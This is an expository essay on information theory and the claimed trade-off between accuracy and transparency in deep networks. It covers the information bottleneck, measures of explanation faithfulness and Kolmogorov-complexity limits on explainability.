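# Information theory and the trade-off between accuracy and transparency in deep networks

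## Accuracy, transparency and the measurement of information

The trade-off between accuracy and transparency is the claim that machine-learning models predict better as they become harder for people to understand. Some models are short enough to read, such as a list of if-then rules or a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. A deep network passes an input through many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units (the weights) until the outputs fit a set of examples. A large network has billions of weights, and a person learns almost nothing by reading them one by one. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another and how short a record of something can be. Researchers have used it to ask when deep networks must be opaque to be accurate,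 and whether the same quantities determine how well the networks resist inputs altered to fool them.

### Where the curve came from

The claimed trade-off usually appears as a graph of accuracy against readability, with a curve that falls from deep networks to decision trees. The idea predates these graphs. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman called it the "Occam dilemma", meaning that simple, interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors. Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which grow many randomly varied trees and combine their votes, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The forests made fewer errors on all ten data sets, but the margin varied widely. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognising letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for predicting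 diabetes. Breiman did not want to give up understanding, and advised getting the accurate model first and then extracting reliable information from it.

The best-known version of the drawing comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. David Gunning's slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) introduced a research programme on explainable models with a scatter plot of techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability, labelled "notional". The programme aimed to develop new techniques that were more explainable and still performed well. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), kept the word "notional" and wrote of an apparent "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. The plot spread despite this label, and a widely read survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), redrew it as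 a "tentative representation". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already objected, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), that the curve was not based on data and that its axes had no units.

Researchers still disagree about whether the trade-off exists. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donor kidneys, treats the performance lost to interpretability as well known and measures it. A system that settled 93.5% of cases with readable rules had an average decision cost 9.1% above that of XGBoost, an opaque ensemble of trees. By contrast, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) presents its results as further evidence that readable models can match opaque ones. Part of the difficulty is measuring interpretability. *Improving Explanations* (2026) reports the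 sceptics' argument that the trade-off seldom shows up in practice, in large part because interpretability has no objective measure. One published attempt at such a measure ranked decision trees low, a result that *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls counter-intuitive.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith give a precise version of the claim in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023): for some real-world tasks, increasing a model's performance necessarily decreases its explainability, and vice versa. This is much weaker than positing a single curve for all of machine learning, because it covers only some tasks. It is still stronger than any list of cases in which an opaque model happened to perform better, because it holds that the trade-off on those tasks is unavoidable. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024),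 a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models for a task contains no interpretable one.

### What people mean by transparency

That condition applies only where transparency restricts the choice of model, and "transparency" often means something else. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes models that people can understand from explanations added afterwards.

A model is readable by design when its structure shows how it works. In Lipton's strictest sense, a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A weaker sense requires each part to have a plain meaning. For example, one branch of a decision tree might hold "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". No family of models is inherently transparent in either sense. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule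 list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model without changing it. The explanation may be a heat map over the pixels of an image, a sentence, a set of similar past cases, or a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The model's predictions do not change, so it loses no accuracy, but the explanation may misrepresent the model.

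In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a language system whose explanations highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would look wrong and warn them of an error, but the explanations would reveal nothing about how the model decides.

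Matching a model's predictions is not enough to explain it either. Jacovi and Goldberg use "fidelity" for the rate at which an explanatory model reproduces the original model's decisions, and Rudin shows how high fidelity can mislead. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race, a second model that relies on race could reproduce most of the predictions while giving a false account of the reasons for them.

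Jacovi and Goldberg expect perfect faithfulness to be unattainable, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information about it. They call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, and they apply the same tests to models that are supposedly interpretable by design. Progress on those tests has been slow, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody observes a model's decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

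### Accuracy, the generalisation gap and robustness

The vertical axis also hides several quantities. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020), use the standard definitions. The risk of a classifier h is its probability of error on a fresh example,

R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y],

and its empirical risk is the share of errors it makes on its training examples. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. A network that fits its training set perfectly and errs on 10% of new cases has a gap of ten percentage points and an accuracy of 90%. A classifier that tosses a fair coin between two labels has an expected gap of zero and an accuracy of 50%. A theory that explains a small gap has therefore not yet explained high accuracy.

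Requiring a model to be interpretable can also affect the two quantities differently. Dziugaite and colleagues represent this requirement by restricting training to an interpretable subset of the available models. The restriction can't improve the accuracy of the best available model, and it can't increase the worst-case gap. With plenty of data, the gap is small with or without the restriction, so accuracy depends on the best available model and falls if the subset lacks a good one. With less data, the restriction can prevent overfitting and raise accuracy.

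Adversarial robustness is a further property. Accuracy averages over the inputs that the world happens to supply, whereas robustness asks about the worst input near each of them. The corresponding risk is

R_ε(h) = P[some x′ within distance ε of x has h(x′) ≠ y],

where ε is small enough that a person would give x and x′ the same label. Lipton notes that image classifiers which do well on fresh test data still fail on images with changes too slight for a person to see, and that this is not overfitting in the classical sense. The gap can be close to zero while robust accuracy is poor.

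### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory starts from probabilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, list the quantities that this research uses most. The first is entropy, the average uncertainty about a value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits of surprise and tails carries −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits. The coin's entropy is the probability-weighted average, 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

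Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known, and mutual information is the reduction:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(y|x)

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight and a witness reports the result, correctly nine times in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so it carries 0.531 bits of information. Mutual information measures how much an ideal listener could learn from the report, even if the report is hard to interpret. If a witness always reports the opposite of the truth, each report therefore carries a full bit, because a listener who knows the habit can reverse it.

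The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

If the coin is 90/10 but fair under Q, the divergence is 0.531 bits. If the coin is fair but 90/10 under Q, the divergence is 0.737 bits, so the order of the two distributions matters. Mutual information is a KL divergence from the true joint distribution of X and Y to the distribution they would have if they were independent.

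Log-loss brings these quantities to bear on prediction. A model that assigns probability Q(y|x) to the label that turns out to be correct pays −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, and most neural classifiers train by minimising the average of this payment. On new data the expected payment splits into two parts:

expected log-loss = H(Y|X) + average D(P(Y|X)‖Q(Y|X)).

Average log-loss is the sum of two parts, the noise in the labels, which no model can remove, and the model's own error. It differs from a simple count of mistakes because it depends on the probabilities a forecaster gives. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, one forecaster might give heads a probability of 90% and another 99%. Both predict heads every time and are right 90% of the time, but the first has an average log-loss of 0.469 bits per toss, while the second has 0.677 because it is overconfident.

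The data-processing inequality limits what any computation can do with a signal. If T depends on Y only through X, then

I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;X).

If a second person relays the witness's report and reverses one report in ten at random, the final report agrees with the coin 82% of the time, and the information in it drops from 0.531 to 0.320 bits. The second person could not have raised it above 0.531 by rephrasing the report. In an ordinary layered network, each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so information about the original input cannot increase with depth. It stays the same when the step is reversible. This limit, called the data processing inequality, applies only to the amount of information. A later layer may well hold fewer bits about the label but in a form that is far easier to use.

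Barez and colleagues caution that these measures do not directly establish causal mechanisms. A layer's activations may carry a full bit of information about whether a photograph was taken indoors, even if no later layer uses that information.

### From probabilities to code lengths

Bits are also units of storage, and the two meanings coincide. Take a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where each word ends. The codeword lengths ℓ(x) must then satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1, a rule known as the Kraft inequality. Short words use up a limited budget, just as high probabilities do. Any probability model Q therefore yields a code with lengths

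ℓ(x) = −log₂ Q(x),

rounded up to whole bits. Four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 get the words 0, 10, 110 and 111, and the average length is 1.75 bits, exactly the entropy. Where the lengths are not whole numbers, coding a long sequence as one block reduces the waste to a bit or two in total. A thousand tosses of the 90/10 coin then take about 469 bits on average. With a code built for a fair coin they take 1,000, and the difference is the KL divergence of 0.531 bits, paid a thousand times.

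A classifier is thus a compressor of labels. If sender and receiver both have the inputs and the trained network, the sender can transmit the labels in as many bits as the network's total log-loss on them. If the receiver lacks the network, the sender must transmit that too, and the full description length is

L(model) + L(data given model).

If a coin comes up heads in 900 of 1,000 tosses, stating the number of heads takes about 10 bits and coding the sequence with that bias takes about 469, for a total of about 479. A model that lists every toss leaves nothing else to code, but the list itself takes 1,000 bits, so memorising the tosses saves nothing. The result always depends on the code used. A network whose weights each take 32 bits in one format may need only a few bits per weight in another, with little change in its predictions.

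Kolmogorov complexity is meant to remove this dependence. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a given object and stops, and switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes it by at most a constant. It applies to a single object, whereas entropy applies to a probability distribution. For example, the first million binary digits of π look like fair coin tosses in simple statistical tests, but a short program can print them. A million real coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the sequence itself. However, no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, which a better compressor may always lower.

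### Which object holds the information

The formulas leave open what X and Y stand for, and work on deep networks fills them in with at least three different objects.

The representation T is the activations of a layer. When the trained weights are fixed and the inputs vary, I(X;T) measures how much information about the input the layer retains. The information bottleneck, the principle of keeping the information about the label while discarding the rest of the input, concerns I(X;T).

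Mutual information can also be measured between the training set S and the weights W. Here S is treated as random, and I(S;W) measures how much one could learn about S from the trained weights. The length of any code for the weights is an upper bound on I(S;W), but the bound can be very loose. A million random 32-bit weights, drawn before anyone has collected data, take 32 million bits to write down but contain no information about the training set.

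Either of the two measures can be high while the other is low. If those random weights define reversible layers, T keeps all the information about each input, although W contains no information about the training data. A last hidden layer that takes only two values holds at most 1 bit about any input, even if the network's weights store every training example exactly.

The explanation is the third object, a message to a reader. Its length is easy to count. If a bank explains each refusal with one of sixteen stock sentences, each explanation conveys at most 4 bits. It is harder to measure how much the reader learns, because that depends on what the reader already knows and can work out. Lipton compares a model's bare output to the answer of an adviser who names one conference when a student asks where to publish. The answer may be correct and still leave the student unable to combine it with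 her own knowledge. Gunning and Aha hold that an explanation's effectiveness has to be judged by how it helps its users, which calls for experiments with people as well as a count of bits.

The phrase "compression makes networks transparent" is ambiguous. It may mean that a layer discards details of its input, that the weights retain little of the training data, or that a short message is enough to explain the result. Evidence for one of these does not establish the other two, and many disputes about information and deep networks come from treating them as the same claim.

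## The view that compression serves accuracy, robustness and explanation together

Some researchers expect accuracy and transparency to rise together, because both benefit when a network discards the irrelevant parts of its input. A layer that keeps only the information that helps predict the label should have less to overfit, give an attacker fewer details to exploit and leave less for a person to explain. Naftali Tishby and collaborators built this view on the information bottleneck. Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto later extended it from a network's representations to its weights.

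### Keeping only what matters

The idea starts from the sufficient statistic, a summary T of data X that keeps everything X reveals about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). Suppose someone picks one of two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and tosses it a hundred times. The number of heads reveals as much about the choice of coin as the full sequence does, because the order of the tosses is irrelevant. The full sequence is also sufficient, but it includes that irrelevant order. Statisticians therefore look for a minimal sufficient statistic, which can be computed from any other sufficient statistic and has the smallest I(X;T) among them. In this example, the number of heads is the minimal sufficient statistic.

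For data such as photographs, a summary that keeps all the information about the label Y may be almost as large as the input X. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) relaxed the definition by letting the summary T be random, so that each input x maps to each value t with probability p(t|x), and by letting it lose some information about Y. They then sought the smallest I(X;T) for a given amount of information about Y. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2020) points out that if the summary must keep all of I(X;Y), the solution is again the minimal sufficient statistic.

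Tishby and colleagues wanted to identify what is relevant in a signal without deciding it by hand. Older theories of lossy compression needed a distortion function, which scores how bad each error is. This is hard to specify for speech because nobody knows exactly which features of a sound matter to a listener. A transcript keeps every word but has far lower entropy than the sound wave. In the bottleneck method, the choice of Y determines what is relevant. The summary should keep whatever distinguishes one word from another if Y is the transcript, or one voice from another if Y is the speaker's identity.

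### The objective and its solution

Putting a price on information about the label turns the task into minimising a single expression over p(t|x):

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The multiplier β is the number of bits about the input that are worth recording to gain one bit about the label. At β = 0, every input maps to the same value of T, so T records nothing about the input. As β grows, T preserves finer distinctions between inputs. The best achievable pairs of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) form a curve in the information plane that rises steeply at first and then flattens, with slope 1/β at each point.

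To find the minimum, Tishby and colleagues vary each probability p(t|x) slightly and ask when the objective stops changing. The cost of recording the input has to balance the loss of predictive information:

log[p(t|x)/p(t)] + β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) = a constant for each x.

The divergence D compares the label's probabilities given the input with its probabilities given only the summary. The constant ensures that the probabilities for each x add up to one. Solving for p(t|x) gives

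p(t|x) = [p(t)/Z(x,β)] exp[−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))],

where Z is the normalising sum. Two photographs that look nothing alike therefore tend to share a summary if they imply similar probabilities for the label. The divergence plays the part of the distortion function, but it comes out of the derivation and nobody had to choose it.

This result is a theorem, though Tishby and colleagues stress that the solution is only formal. The quantities p(t) and p(y|t) on the right-hand side themselves depend on p(t|x):

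p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|t).

The procedure starts from a guess, computes the three distributions in turn and repeats until they stop changing. It converges, but not necessarily to the best solution. It also requires the true joint distribution of X and Y, which is unknown in most machine-learning problems.

### An example with four values

Suppose X takes four equally likely values, so recording it exactly takes 2 bits, and the label Y is 0 or 1. Merging the values of X in pairs gives a representation T with two equally likely values, which reduces I(X;T) from 2 bits to 1. How much information about Y is lost depends on how similar the distribution of Y is for the two values in each pair.

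| P(Y=1) for the four values | I(T;Y) with all four kept | I(T;Y) after merging in pairs | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | none |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.325 bits | 0.278 bits | 0.047 bits |

In the first case, compression loses no information about Y, because both members of a pair give the same probabilities for Y. In the second case, the merged pair predicts Y=1 with probability 0.8, which is too low for one member and too high for the other. The expected log-loss rises by 0.047 bits per prediction, which equals the information lost. The rate of wrong guesses stays at 20%, because the best guess for each value does not change. Compression therefore reduces accuracy here only if the measure of accuracy takes the predicted probabilities into account.

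In the first case, the merged code scores better than keeping all four values for any value of the multiplier β. In the second, merging removes 1 bit of information about the input and 0.047 bits about the label, so it scores better as long as β is below about 21. Below about 3.6, merging all four values together scores better than keeping two pairs.

Codes that assign values partly at random can do better than any of these. Suppose that, in the second case, β = 5 and the procedure starts from two summaries that predict Y=1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The value with a probability of 0.7 has a divergence of 0.041 bits from the first summary and 0.841 bits from the second. The formula gives odds of 2^(5×0.8), or 16 to 1, in favour of the first summary, so the value goes to that summary about 94% of the time. For the value with a probability of 0.9, the odds are 256 to 1.

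The optimism of the bottleneck view depends on real inputs consisting mostly of detail that can be discarded without losing information about the label. That is plausible for much of the detail in a photograph, which holds vastly more bits than its label, but the theory does not guarantee it. Where compression does remove information about the label, the objective trades one against the other.

### Layers as successive summaries

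Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the method to deep networks. For successive layers T₁, T₂ and so on, the data-processing inequality gives two chains:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

Each layer has a place in the information plane, and one can compare it with the most compressed summary that keeps as much information about the label as the layer does. This makes it possible to evaluate each hidden layer separately, whereas an ordinary error rate measures only the output. A good network would lose information about the input from layer to layer while keeping nearly all the information about the label. Moving to deeper layers would resemble lowering β.

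The two inequalities are theorems, but they only stop information from increasing. To argue that a network ought to compress, Tishby and Zaslavsky turned to an earlier bound for learning from finite samples. If T has K possible values, Y has |Y| possible values and there are n training examples, then

true I(T;Y) ≤ estimated I(T;Y) + O(K|Y|/√n).

A similar bound applies to I(X;T). Neither bound depends on the number of possible inputs, so estimates can be reliable when the set of summaries is small, even if the inputs are huge images. Tishby and Zaslavsky replaced K, the number of summaries, with an effective number, 2^I(X;T), so that each bit a layer discards halves the error term. They concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization".

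This conclusion goes beyond the bound. Because the bound limits the error in the worst case, a small K guarantees a good estimate, but the estimate can also be good when K is large. Replacing K with 2^I(X;T) is also an approximation that is not in the original theorem. Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to think that existing training methods would reach the optimum, though they believed trained layers would move towards it. They also conjectured that the best places for layers lie just after the critical values of β at which groups in the best summary split or merge.

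Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, also predicted that training with stochastic gradient descent has two phases. This standard method repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small random batch of examples. I(T;Y) should first rise in a short fitting phase, as the network learns the labels. I(X;T) should then fall in a much longer compression phase, while the training error stays low.

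The proposed cause of compression is the randomness of the batches. Early in training, most batches change the weights in similar ways. Once the error is small, the differences between batches outweigh the average change, and the weights drift at random among settings that fit the examples about equally well. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this drift maximises the uncertainty about X that remains once T is known, and so minimises I(X;T). They based this prediction on experiments with small networks and expected it to hold for larger ones.

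### Training with a bottleneck

If compression helps, one could also train networks to compress. The exact solution is infeasible to compute for images because it requires averages over every possible input. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced the two mutual information terms with bounds that a network can compute.

The first bound uses a decoder, a network that turns T into label probabilities q(y|t):

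I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average of [−log q(Y|T)].

The average on the right is the decoder's log-loss. A poor decoder has a higher loss, so the bound may underestimate how informative T is, but it never overestimates it. The entropy H(Y) does not depend on the network, so raising the bound only requires lowering the usual classification loss.

The second bound replaces p(t), the distribution of T over all inputs, with a fixed distribution r(t), here a standard bell curve in each dimension:

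I(X;T) ≤ average over x of D(p(t|x)‖r(t)).

Any mismatch between r(t) and the real p(t) makes the right-hand side larger, so it never understates the information retained.

Random noise keeps I(X;T) finite. In an ordinary layer with continuous activations, every input can have its own exact point, and a single activation can in principle hold unlimited bits. Alemi and colleagues had the encoder output a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each dimension of T, and then drew

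t = μ(x) + σ(x)ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Each input occupies a cloud of possible values, and inputs whose clouds overlap are hard to tell apart. A cloud with mean 0 and spread 1 matches r(t) and costs nothing, while one with mean 2 and spread 0.5 costs 3.3 bits. Because ε does not depend on the weights, ordinary gradient methods can train the network through the noise. Averaged over the N training examples, the loss is

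(1/N) Σ { E[−log q(yₙ|tₙ)] + β D(p(t|xₙ)‖r(t)) }.

The first term rewards prediction and the second penalizes information kept about the input. Here β multiplies the compression term instead of the prediction term, a swap that *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) also notes, so a large β now means strong compression. This β corresponds to 1/β in the original objective.

Both versions assume that T depends on the label only through the input. According to *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019), the deep version also assumes that the label depends on the input only through T, which is exactly true only when T is sufficient.

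The bounds are proven, but only experiments can show whether the loss built from them yields better networks. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues used it to cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%, slightly lower than other methods of reducing overfitting achieved. The best networks kept roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image. Errors rose sharply once the layer held less than about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), the minimum needed to distinguish ten digits.

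They then tried ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, starting from features that a previously trained network had extracted. The bottleneck network reached 80.12% accuracy while keeping about 45 bits per image. A comparable network without noise reached 78.75%, and the noisy network with β = 0 reached 78.87% while keeping over 10,000 bits. These results are good evidence that strong compression need not reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence that it improves accuracy, since the original network, with no bottleneck, scored 80.4%. Alemi and colleagues attributed the shortfall to imperfect settings or too little training.

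### From discarded detail to invariance

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, asked what a compressed representation leaves out. They define a nuisance N as anything that affects the input but is independent of the label, such as the lighting in a photograph of an object. A representation is invariant to N if I(T;N) = 0. For any sufficient representation they prove that

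I(T;N) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the information in T beyond what the label requires. The proof starts from the fact that T depends on the label and the nuisance only through the input, so I(T;Y,N) ≤ I(X;T). I(T;Y,N) equals I(T;N) + I(T;Y|N). Because Y and N are independent, I(T;Y|N) is at least I(T;Y), which equals I(X;Y) when T is sufficient.

In the first four-value example, the position of an input within its pair is 1 bit of nuisance information. A representation that keeps all four values retains that bit, and the theorem allows up to 2 − 0.531 = 1.469 bits. Merging the two values in each pair removes the bit and lowers the limit to 0.469 bits, which equals the noise in the labels, H(Y|X).

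Achille and Soatto also prove a partial converse. Some nuisance always comes within H(Y|X) of the limit, so when the input determines the label exactly, a sufficient representation is invariant to all nuisances if and only if it is minimal. A programmer therefore does not need to list the nuisances in advance, since removing the excess information removes them all. However, a nuisance must be independent of the label. If most photographs of cows show grass, grass does not count as a nuisance, and a sufficient representation may have to keep it.

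The same paper links representations to weights. Achille and Soatto multiply each weight by random noise with a variance parameter α, so that noisier weights can hold less information about the training data. They analyse one linear layer, assuming that its inputs are uncorrelated and its activations approximately Gaussian. Under these conditions

g(α) ≤ [I(X;T) + TC(T)] / (number of units in T) ≤ g(α) + c,

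where g(α) = −½ log(1 − e^(−α)) and c is small when the layer has many inputs. The total correlation TC(T) measures how far the units are from being statistically independent. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 lowers g from about 3.3 bits per unit to 0.33. Reducing the information in the weights therefore tightens a limit on two things at once, how much the layer retains about its input and how entangled its units are.

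For a network of several layers, Achille and Soatto prove only an upper limit on I(X;T), which they note may be loose. Ordinary training also adds no such noise to the weights. Their argument that it still favours low information relies on flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Weights at a flat minimum need fewer bits because one can store them with less precision. But the claim that stochastic gradient descent leads to flat minima rests on indirect evidence and on other results that hold under certain conditions.

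Achille and Soatto tested the link on handwritten digits partly covered by ten small squares in random places. As they reduced the information in the weights, the representation contained less information about the squares but just as much about the digit, although their estimate of the information about the squares, I(T;N), had no guaranteed accuracy. In a second test, they reconstructed photographs of faces from a network's representation. With stronger compression, the reconstructions kept the hair colour and expression, which the network had learnt to label, but showed different backgrounds and hairstyles.

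### Less to overfit, attack and explain

Compression is expected to improve accuracy by reducing the generalisation gap. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that it largely explains why deep networks do not overfit. In his later doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv (2022) wrote that compressing the input by M bits helps as much as multiplying the number of training examples by 2^M.

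If a layer sorts inputs into K groups and each group gets one of two labels, there are 2^K possible rules. A standard bound on the gap between training and test error then grows with √(K/n), where n is the number of training examples, so halving the number of groups lowers the bound as much as doubling the number of examples. This bound holds if the groups are fixed without using the training labels. But a network learns its groups from those labels, and if it memorises them, the gap can be large even when the layer keeps little information about the input, measured by I(X;T). Achille and Soatto's penalty on information in the weights addresses this problem, because a network has to store memorised labels in its weights.

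Alemi and colleagues' intuition about robustness is that each image maps to a cloud, so a small, idiosyncratic change to its pixels should be hard to pass through the bottleneck. Their own first tests against attacks were encouraging, but no theorem supports the intuition. Mutual information is an average over inputs, so a limit on I(X;T) does not prevent the encoder from turning a tiny change in one image into a large shift of its cloud, and attackers look for such worst cases. Invariance to nuisances doesn't guarantee robustness either, because an attacker can also use faint patterns that do predict the label.

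The hope that compression helps with explanation goes back to the 1999 paper, in which Tishby and colleagues wrote that understanding a signal requires specifying which features of X play a role, as well as predicting Y. A bottleneck seems to do this. In the first four-value example, one sentence can describe the whole model: two of the values make Y=1 90% likely, and the other two make it 10% likely. If a layer's units are also close to independent, as Achille and Soatto's result gives some reason to expect, a person might study them one at a time. The objective can also apply to an explanation itself, with T as the message to the reader. But none of these papers tested whether people understand compressed networks better.

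Another difficulty, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge, is that mutual information stays the same under any reshuffling of the inputs, so it cannot distinguish a simple rule from a complicated one. Their experiments used 4,096 possible inputs, each a string of twelve binary digits. A layer that splits these inputs in half by the first digit retains 1 bit about the input, and so does a layer that splits them in half at random. A person can state the first rule in a few words, but writing down the second takes about 4,090 bits. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby address this by making the labels slightly noisy, so that inputs near the boundary between two classes have less certain labels than inputs far from it. The label probabilities then contain some information about the shape of the boundary.

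Even if the remedy works, it would not make individual neurons interpretable. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby inferred from the random drift of the weights that a great many different networks perform almost equally well. They concluded that interpreting a single neuron or weight is "practically meaningless". On their account, compression can simplify the distinctions a whole layer makes, but inspecting its units one by one will reveal very little.

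## The view that a complex world forces a price for transparency

Compression helps both accuracy and explanation as long as it removes only irrelevant detail. A second group of researchers argues that when the relevant detail is itself complicated, a model that predicts well must contain that complexity, and so must any exact account of the model. A shorter account therefore has to be inexact or describe a model that predicts less well.

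Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. Two later papers state limits of this kind as theorems about Kolmogorov complexity. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, compares an explanation with the model it describes. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also consider the task the model performs.

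### Too few short programs

Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand. "Simple enough" means that K(g), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g, is at most some limit k. The explanation error at complexity k is the smallest error that any such g achieves:

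ε_f(k) = min E(f,g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k.

Here E is either the largest disagreement between f and g on any input or the average disagreement over a distribution D of inputs. The error can't rise as k grows, and it is zero once k reaches K(f), because f then counts as its own explanation.

Most functions have no short exact explanation because there are too few short programs. At most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have programs of k bits or fewer. A function that takes ten yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer must cover 2^10 = 1,024 cases, so there are 2^1024 such functions. Programs of up to 1,000 bits can compute fewer than 2^1001 of them, or about one in eight million.

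Rao also claims that allowing an explanation to be approximate barely shortens it. For almost every function of n yes-or-no inputs, Rao says, any explanation more than about n bits shorter than the full table of answers is wrong in at least a quarter of cases. This is too strong. With twenty inputs, the table has 1,048,576 answers. A program could store the first 600,000 and guess whichever answer is more common among the rest. It would be wrong in at most about 21% of cases and be over 400,000 bits shorter than the table. Rao's proof adds up the chances that each short program does well. That sum is small only for programs shorter than about 18% of the table's length, and the claim does hold in that range.

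Nearly all the functions in this count have random outputs, so no network could learn them from examples. For a particular model, the relevant result is Rao's complexity gap theorem. If K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x. If g agreed with f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so K(f) would be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

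The theorem is sound, but it follows almost directly from the definition of K and guarantees only that g and f disagree on at least one input. It also compares g with the shortest program for f, which may be far smaller than the network. If a network with a billion weights has learnt to add ten-digit numbers without error, a few lines of code explain its outputs exactly. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites the theorem and argues for a stronger conclusion, that the valuable part of a model is identical to the unexplainable part. The theorem does not support this conclusion, because the disagreement may occur on inputs that nobody cares about.

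### Inputs that never occur

According to Rao, any explanation with k below K(f) has an error above zero, both on average and in the worst case. The proof for the average case works only if D gives every input a nonzero probability. Suppose a classifier answers "no" to every photograph that occurs, but follows a long random table on arrays of static that never occur. K(f) is then very large, but the explanation "always no" has an average error of zero.

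Rao tries to cover this case by replacing f with a simpler function that agrees with it wherever data occur. Rao asserts that the simpler function, plus corrections for the other inputs, would describe f in fewer than K(f) bits, which is impossible. But the corrections may take as many bits as the random table, so there is no contradiction.

The gap in the proof is important because images normally fall under the exception. Almost every possible array of pixels looks like static, and a network gives some answer to each one. If an explanation only has to be right about real photographs, the complexity of the network's answers to all the other arrays doesn't matter. It does matter if an attacker chooses the inputs, since an attacker can use ones that don't occur in ordinary data.

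### Smooth models with many inputs

Rao obtains more specific results for functions that change gradually. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. To explain such a function on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, Rao cuts the cube into a grid and lets g take a single value in each cell. With L = 1 and a permitted error of δ = 0.1, this construction needs 64 cells in two dimensions and about a trillion in ten. For a fixed d, the number of bits that suffice is of the order of

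(L/δ)^d log(L/δ).

This is an upper limit, and many functions need far less. For example, a function that returns its first input has a short exact description in any number of dimensions. Rao therefore adds a lower limit, claiming that the worst-case error of any k-bit explanation is at least proportional to L·2^(−k/d). This is false as stated, because a constant function is L-Lipschitz for every L and a very short program reproduces it exactly. Even if the limit were right, it would only make k grow in proportion to d, so it couldn't show that the exponential growth is unavoidable.

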